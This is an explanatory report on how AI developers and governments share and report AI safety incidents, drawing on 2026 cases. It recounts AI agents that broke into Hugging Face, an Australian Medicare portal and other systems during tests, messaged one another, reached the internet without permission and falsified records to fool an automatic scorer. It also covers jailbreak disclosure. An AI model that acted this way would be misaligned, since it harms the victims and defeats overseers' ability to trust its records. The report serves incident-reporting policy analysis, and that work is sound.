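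Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up an AI safety organization, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of a report by The Information, says that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to first agree on standards among themselves.

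SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors and define what the companies' voluntary safety promises require in practice. It would also set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, which is its main connection with sharing. If all developers described incidents in the same way, they could compare them more easily. But the reported plan does not have SAFA pass jailbreaks or indicators between companies, so the Forum's agreement would still be necessary.

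FINRA's power comes from law and federal supervision, which the comparison with SAFA leaves out. The law requires most American stockbrokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. That supervision also helps defend the rules against antitrust lawsuits. SAFA would have no such law or supervisor behind it, so a developer could ignore its reporting rules and a rival could sue over them.

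The companies have not settled who may join. They don't expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models at first, though models that cross a capability threshold could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to smaller competitors. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public concern.

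### Who is left outside

A leak is less likely in a small group. Suppose each company that receives a collection of jailbreaks has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. In a group of six, five companies receive it, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. In a group of 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63%.

But a small group also leaves vulnerable models unprotected. If six developers block a jailbreak and a seventh never hears about it, an attacker can still use it on the seventh's model. xAI and the French developer Mistral are not members of the Forum. In February the Forum said it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. In May it was still working on this, and it does not seem to have announced any new participants since.

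The Open Secure AI Alliance, which plans its own exchange, has instead chosen a large membership. It lists more than 100 companies, including Mistral, and the Linux Foundation is vetting hundreds more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are not on the list. When a questioner suggested that members might not want to share with rivals, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that some would ask whether sharing was good for their company, and pointed to the number of participants. That number is poor evidence of trust, since a company can join without contributing anything. Microsoft belongs to both groups, but the Forum's rules on how members use shared information probably prevent it from passing on what it learns there.

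How widely developers should share threat information depends on how much harm a leak would do. A leaked list of fraudulent accounts does little harm, so developers could share it with a hundred companies. They should share a working jailbreak for biological weapons only with the few companies whose models have the flaw it exploits, whether or not those companies belong to the Forum.

Independent researchers find many of the flaws, but they are also outside the developers' sharing arrangements. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that could help with such weapons, but researchers must first sign agreements not to reveal their findings without permission. If the same jailbreak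 works on another company's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 requires no such agreement and explicitly allows researchers to tell other affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take reports from anyone, rate them with outside experts, notify all affected developers at once and publish statistics after a limited period of secrecy. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done much of this for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the centre. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond, and some may prefer not to, because a written record that they knew about a flaw could help someone sue them.

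Governments outside the United States are not part of the Forum's exchange either, although people in their countries use the same models. In November 2026 Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten AI companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, promised to provide early warnings. Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the promise. If OpenAI learns of a jailbreak in a Google model through the Forum, it may have to choose between warning Canada and keeping Google's confidence.

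## Reporting incidents caused by a developer's own AI

The Forum's agreement mostly covers threats from outsiders, such as intruders, copiers and people who write jailbreaks. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A developer in that position has the best evidence of what happened and is also the most likely to be blamed.

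Suppose Alder tests an AI agent meant to look for fraud, and the agent breaks into Birch's network. Alder discovers the break-in in its logs a month later, but Birch hasn't noticed it. If Alder stays silent, Birch keeps a weakness it doesn't know about, and Alder avoids a lawsuit.

Let D be what Alder loses by telling Birch now, F what it loses if it stays silent and somebody exposes the incident, and p the chance of exposure. Alder expects to lose less by staying silent if pF < D, or p < D/F. If D is 10 and F is 20, that holds whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%.

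In some of the 2026 cases the chance was probably much lower than that. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations, none of which had noticed, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that an Australian agency might never have discovered its own breach if OpenAI had not told it. Both companies came forward anyway, so they don't act on this calculation alone, but a reporting rule has to work for companies that do.

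### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026 while taking a test of their hacking skills. The table combines Hugging Face's first notice with the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
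| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to agents in the hacking test and advised that the test could continue | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | Staff found a compromised internal service, took it offline and resumed hacking tests two days later | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the attack | It was under attack, and it cut off the intruder |
| 16 July | What Hugging Face announced | An AI agent system was responsible, but not whose |
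| 17 July | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data | The same |
| 19 July | A new alert led staff to begin stopping the test, but they saw no link to Hugging Face | The same |
| 20 July | Its agents had stored Hugging Face passwords and keys, which it reported to Hugging Face | It had already replaced two of them, and its own evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server |

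On 17 July OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact without realising that OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first message to 16 July.) Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack in general terms, without indicators. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name of the OpenAI server. If it knew the name by 16 July, it could have published it or sent it to other AI companies, and OpenAI's staff could have recognised it at once.

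OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was responsible, a day after making the connection. It stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is only partly right. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the link to the attack emerged when OpenAI contacted the victim. OpenAI also acknowledges in the technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that in early July the managers in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

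Hugging Face had already reported a crime by the time OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, although its chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A developer that reports its own agents may therefore be providing the police with evidence.

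Both companies later corrected their accounts. OpenAI had described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later explained that it was a research prototype never intended for release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and promised to notify the services' owners. Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July and corrected part of it on 30 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The corrections don't seem to have done either company much harm, which suggests that a company can safely publish early if it makes clear what it doesn't yet know.

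### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. On 26 August the two organisations published a 91-page analysis and OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

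Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read messages the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI.

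| Open to the investigators | Closed to them |
|---|---|
| Seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI added | Whether the attack was part of a wider pattern |
| Events from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts began on 7 July or later | Agents' behaviour in May, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| Transcripts and messages that OpenAI retrieved for them | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, or to the main model involved |
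| The agents' reasoning | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat |

OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The reviewers also persuaded OpenAI to supply many more transcripts. On their first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, found with a simpler and broader search.

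The evidence had problems that a bank's server logs seldom have. The agents had falsified part of the record in at least 96 transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler falsifications. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

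OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published analysis. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also admit that a harsh analysis might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern affected their wording and redactions, though they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have this concern, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

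The agreed scope gave the outside investigators no mandate to look for other victims, an omission that soon became important. OpenAI's security staff had documented a separate breach, in Australia, by 12 August, two weeks before the two documents appeared. OpenAI had not yet told the Australian government.

### How long the victims waited

The Hugging Face attack prompted developers to search their old test records, and more cases followed. A dash in the table means that neither the Associated Press timeline nor Lowenstein Sandler's comparison of three of the cases gives a date.

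| Victim and operator of the AI | Event | Operator's discovery | Notice to victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | After 21 July | 27 July | 30 July |
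| Philadelphia police, who received a false tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | – | – | 9 October |
| Three companies (Google) | May | – | – | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| One company (Meta) | – | – | – | 5 August |
| Users of the software site GitHub (UK AI Security Institute) | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication, exact date – | 4 August |

The time before an incident is reported includes the time taken to discover it and the time taken to disclose it, and each needs a different remedy. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its three break-ins, but it notified the victims within six days of starting a review of about 141,000 test runs. Better monitoring would have led to earlier discovery, while a legal deadline for reporting would have changed little. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and then at least 29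 more to report it. A deadline could have removed most of those 29 days.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did best on both parts. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, staff contained the agent within about an hour, and the institute published a preliminary account a week later. It had deliberately turned on internet access, so its staff had reason to watch for trouble, and it has no customers to lose. Still, the institute couldn't give a complete account alone, because it had only summaries of the reasoning of the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic published its own review on 23 October, 80 days after the institute's account.

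Google's case is harder to assess because some dates are missing. What Google has confirmed is consistent with it learning about the break-ins only in September, which would mean its monitoring was slow, or in May, which would mean it said nothing publicly for months.

### An email to a public inbox

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

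OpenAI emailed its notice to an address that the public uses to report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Some of that delay was the government's fault, but OpenAI would have avoided nearly all of it by telephoning the coordinator in August.

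Kwon apologised at the hearing on 6 October and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information". By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also told the hearing OpenAI now notified affected parties immediately.

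Nine days later his colleague Chris Lehane described a looser rule. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, he said OpenAI contacts an organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something", but he did not commit to a deadline. OpenAI could have defended most of the Medicare delay under that rule, since it spent those weeks becoming confident. Lehane did make the reasonable point that some governments want to hear at once and others want a thorough analysis first. A short notice followed by a longer report would satisfy both.

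Organisations notified late can also lose evidence, because many delete old logs. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies that use AI agents to check which records would still exist after 90 days. Services Australia received its notice 83 days after the breach.

### Testing the reporting laws on the Medicare breach

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over DseWiki and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Some legal duties did exist, however. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, had described how the company's practices aligned with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. New York's RAISE Act will add a third set of duties on 1 January 2027.

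| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Largely California's definition | Death or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
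| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Probably similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

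California's law probably did not cover the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The only other ground that might apply is deception of the developer, but the public accounts describe an agent that deceived nobody at OpenAI, and it would be hard to connect stolen health statistics to a catastrophe. New York's law was not yet in force, and it probably would not have covered the breach either.

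The Hugging Face attack is a closer case under California's definition, because the agents falsified some of their own records. But they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. This test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue for or against applying this exclusion.

The EU code comes closest to covering the Medicare breach, since an AI agent that breaks into a government website could count as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and the agent was internal and attacked a website outside the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found a similar gap in the DseWiki case, which was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. OpenAI still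 reported that incident to the European Commission.

If all three laws had applied and OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, its reports would have been due in New York on 15 August, in Brussels on 17 August and in California on 27 August. All three deadlines fall before 10 September, but none of the reports would have gone to Australia. The laws require notice to an authority and leave officials to decide whether anyone tells the victim.

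Data-breach laws generally require an organisation that has lost personal data to tell the people concerned, but they put no duty on whoever took it. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry they would welcome such a requirement. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Whether sharing should start a legal clock

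The Forum fears that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report, and the cases of 2026 show how that might happen. The testing company Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies. Its spokesperson said that Meta's case involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. If Anthropic had privately warned Google and Meta as soon as it suspected the fault, and receiving the warning had started a 72-hour reporting deadline, their lawyers might have preferred that the companies not receive it.

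But CNA notes that under voluntary disclosure, AI companies often revealed these incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Better sharing among developers would not have fixed this, because Services Australia and Hugging Face don't belong to the Forum. Members could have exchanged reports about the Medicare breach all summer without its victim learning of it.

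The two arguments are compatible if the law ties the reporting duty to the event rather than to the message about it. A developer would then have to report when its own records show that its AI entered somebody else's system without permission, whether or not it had told a competitor. Near misses could stay in voluntary channels, as the Forum wants. The alert of 27 June belonged there, since OpenAI has found no sign that the activity behind it had yet harmed anyone outside the company.

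But a deadline that starts at discovery also rewards companies that don't look for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it chose to search 141,000 test runs. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, which costs more than $500,000 a day. A competitor that never searched would have nothing to report and would appear safer than either. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to check their test records regularly and whenever they receive a credible warning.

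OpenAI responded on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, the industry's term for behaviour that the developer did not intend. It came with six reports from the previous six months. That is more than most of its competitors have offered, but OpenAI decides which cases to include and can change the rules when it likes.

### Immunity, confidentiality and notice

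Legislators could make it cheaper for a developer to report, limit who reads the report, or require it to tell the victim.

| Rule | Likely effect in the Medicare case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited immunity for prompt reports | OpenAI's lawyers would have had less reason to wait | A developer that expects nobody to find out can still stay silent |
| Confidential report to an authority | Officials could have compared the breach with other developers' cases in August | Services Australia might have learned nothing |
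| Compulsory notice to the victim | Services Australia could have fixed the flaw and saved its logs in August | The victim may publish or sue, so developers may search less thoroughly |

In the calculation at the start, immunity lowers D, the cost of telling Birch. Suppose D falls from 10 to 4, but only for developers that report on time. Silence is then cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below 4/20, or 20%, instead of 50%. If a large fine for concealment raised F from 20 to 40, that threshold would be 25% without immunity and 10% with it. If the real chance of exposure is 5%, immunity and the fine together aren't enough, and the law also has to make exposure more likely, for example by giving auditors access to test records or protecting employees who speak up.

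Immunity should not cover the victim's losses. Aviation's reporting system spares pilots a penalty for honest mistakes but not for accidents, and an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network is much closer to an accident. A fair version would protect a developer from regulators' fines if it reported within the deadline, and stop opponents from using the notice itself as an admission in court. The victim could still use other evidence to claim compensation. They might have a serious case, since Lowenstein Sandler points out that laws against unauthorised access may be relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

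The 2015 Act offers developers little help here because it protects companies for sharing information about an incident, but not for causing it. Its protection also doesn't cover sharing with foreign governments, so it wouldn't apply to a notice to Services Australia.

Compulsory notice to the victim matters most, because only the victim can fix the vulnerability. The notice could be two sentences long, and the developer could send it within 72 hours of a staff member judging a breach likely. If an automatic filter alone could trigger notices, a search of 50 petabytes would bury other organisations in false alarms. The developer should also send a copy to the national cybersecurity agency in case the victim overlooks the email. The confidential report to an authority can follow a few weeks later, when the developer knows more.

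### Talks in Washington and commitments in Paris

Governments have started to discuss such rules but have adopted few so far. On 12 November President Trump's AI task force considered national standards for how developers report safety incidents. Its vice-chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress but announced no trigger or deadline. The advisers discussed legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure, which would help a power company that reports an attack but not the developer whose agent carried it out.

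Libnanews (2026) reports that developers in the Paris call, which President Macron had organised three days earlier, promised to provide information about known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and that supporters backed better incident reporting. The French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties. Libnanews counts seven participating companies and Canadian coverage counts ten signatories, perhaps because the call stayed open to new supporters. Google's absence from the list matters because its break-ins became public only after a newspaper asked about them. Britain wants to continue the discussion at the G20, where it holds the presidency in 2027.

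The task force met again on 3 December, this time with the six companies that have signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who reads test records could make incidents much more likely to be exposed. But the White House's statement, as CNA summarises it, includes no duty to report incidents, so an auditor who finds another Medicare breach may be free to tell only the company that hired him.

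## Exchanging AI warnings between rival governments

When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the American company had to warn a friendly government. If the agent had entered a Chinese government website, OpenAI would have had to warn its government's main rival. China could have used the warning to fix the flaw, but also to learn what American models can do and how closely American companies watch them. Similar worries have prevented many arms agreements.

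### How much openness an agreement can bear

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who come to count banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. A state faces a similar dilemma when it can't reveal a rival's cheating without exposing its own informant.

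In their model, one state may arm in secret, while the other watches it and can respond with an arms race or a war. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it a bad bet. It must also not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. In simplified notation, the requirement for catching cheats is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

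The right side is the arming state's expected gain from cheating for one round, where G is its gain if the secret programme succeeds, λ is the chance of success, k is the cost and δ is the discount factor. The left side is its expected loss, where S is the most that the other state can offer for good behaviour. The arming state loses S if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons. It also loses S if the programme fails and the monitors notice, which they do with probability τ.

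Suppose, with invented figures, that the two states are dividing something worth 100. An arms race would give the watching state 60 and the other state 30, and waste 10, so S is 10. Successful arming would raise the other state's share from 30 to 80, so G is 50. If λ is 0.1, k is 1 and δ is 0.99, then τ, the share of arming attempts the watching state notices, must be at least 33%. The watching state would therefore need inspectors if its satellites and spies noticed only 10% of attempts, but not if they noticed a third.

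The inspectors' findings may then make a conflict worth more to the watching state than the original 60. The arming state won't accept less than about 34, because it could get that much by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. That leaves at most about 66 for the watching state. If inspection makes a conflict worth more than that to it, no division satisfies both states.

| | Inspectors learn little else | Inspectors learn a lot else |
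|---|---|---|
| Military gain to the watching state for each extra 10 points of detection | 1 | 4 |
| Detection needed | 36% | 52% |
| Value of a conflict to the watching state at that level | 63 | 77 |
| Result | Agreement possible | No agreement |

The detection needed is higher in the last column because a state that has already exposed its weaknesses has less to lose by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected it could learn how to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it suspended its programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which needed inspectors.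 In the 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty used a sensor at a factory gate, which showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

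An agreement to limit AI would probably face a severe version of the problem. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive for anything that is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, and an AI model is all three. Vaynman and Volpe study how such overlap between military and civilian uses affects cooperation in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). An inspector in a data centre could see a company's security equipment and commercial work as well as what the agreement covered.

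Other writers doubt that monitoring is the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Coe and Vaynman would answer that hostile aims don't matter if monitors catch cheating immediately, since both sides still save the cost of the race. This assumes that leaders want to save that cost, but a government that expects to win the race soon may not.

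Exchanging warnings requires less goodwill than limiting weapons, and much less monitoring. If the United States tells China that an AI agent has entered a Chinese network, Chinese engineers can check their own machines without inspecting anything in America, though they can't check whether the United States has withheld other incidents. A binding duty to report every serious incident would therefore require inspectors. A voluntary channel doesn't need them, but it lets each side choose which incidents to report.

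### What a rival would learn from each kind of cooperation

Warnings are only one form of cooperation on AI safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of cooperating in four areas. These are verification (ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used), protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (including shared computers and software) and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

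| Area | Pushes AI abilities forward generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

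These ratings are judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues don't weigh the benefits of each area. They rate protocols favourably because these mostly record what everyone already knows. They rate evaluations less favourably because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved its results on many tasks. Tests of hacking or weapons skills may also require secret knowledge of those subjects.

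Bucknall and colleagues place standards for AI incidents among the protocols. They suggest that governments could agree on what counts as an incident, what a report should contain and who should receive it. A shared report form reveals almost nothing about either country's models until a government fills it in, and the risk then depends on which fields the sender completes.

### Four earlier channels

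During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The two governments opened a direct teletype link the following year. It carried text because a hurried telephone call through interpreters could have made misunderstandings worse. Operators have tested it every hour since, often with passages of literature.

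The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that he was sending aircraft to the scene. Without that message, the Soviet navy, which was nearby, might have seen the aircraft on radar and thought that the United States was joining the war.

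The same link has also carried lies. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter called this obviously false, since the Afghan president who had supposedly invited them had been killed in the Soviet operation.

A 1971 agreement supplemented the hotline by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and of unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these created such a risk. There is little public evidence that either side used the agreement. In November 1979 a training tape made American computers falsely show a Soviet missile attack. Brezhnev complained to Carter five days later, after newspapers had reported the mistake. In October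 1986 Gorbachev promptly told Reagan about a fire on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda, although it isn't clear that he was acting under the agreement. Six months earlier the Soviet government had said nothing about the Chernobyl accident, which the agreement didn't cover, until Swedish instruments detected the fallout.

The United States and Russia extended these arrangements to cyber incidents in June 2013. Their emergency response teams would exchange technical indicators, and officials could ask about suspicious incidents over the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres. A secure telephone line would connect a senior Russian security official with the White House cybersecurity coordinator, then Michael Daniel. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia's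 reply was reportedly noncommittal, and WikiLeaks continued to publish emails that Russian hackers had stolen. The link worked as intended, but clear communication can't prevent deliberate interference.

In September 2015 the United States and China promised to respond promptly to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity, and planned a hotline for problems with those requests. They held several meetings, but there seems to be no public record of the hotline being used in a real incident. The two presidents also promised that their governments wouldn't steal trade secrets by hacking. FireEye found a large fall in intrusions by suspected Chinese groups, but the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. By late 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the promise.

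A government can also decline to answer. When the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing may have wanted to show its anger, or its officials may not have agreed on what to say. A channel for AI warnings needs staff who are allowed to accept a technical warning even when their leaders aren't speaking to each other.

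### The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. He kept export controls on computer chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced an agreement. The table compares the agreement's text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

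| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the two texts probably mean the same thing. But a lawyer could argue that the term excludes an ordinary program that shuts down a hospital. Neither text defines "incident". The Chinese list also mentions a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

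The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Those methods belong to the evaluations area, so officials would need to agree on which tests to leave out.

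A week later, the public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Bessent planned to discuss the channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen, where the leaders were meeting again. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that earlier talks between the two men had produced few tangible results. Hours before the American delegation left for Asia, the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips.

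Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act alone in major military actions. In Xinhua's account, Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. That understanding would go further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which concerned decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it gives officials little to apply, because it is unwritten and only the American side has described it in detail.

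By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was operating, named its operators or defined an incident. The channel might exist in secret, although secrecy would be odd for a measure meant to reassure. The 1963 hotline agreement was published, and it specified the cable's route and which country would supply the printers. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them a chance to publish similar details.

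Rival governments will first need a threshold for warnings, because a channel that reported every case of unauthorised access by an AI agent would soon make the urgent ones hard to find. They could reserve the channel for cases where AI has entered a system in the other country and could interrupt medical care, electricity, communications or military command. Their emergency response teams could exchange information about the other cases.

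### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American developer sends an AI agent to collect medical statistics. At 2.10 one morning, Chinese time, the agent gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The developer notices an hour later, stops the agent and tells Washington. Programs the agent left behind are still running, and nobody in Chengdu has noticed them. An American official drafts a warning.

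| Field | Draft | What it would reveal to China |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Entry at 2.10 a.m. today; activity may be continuing | How quickly Americans noticed |
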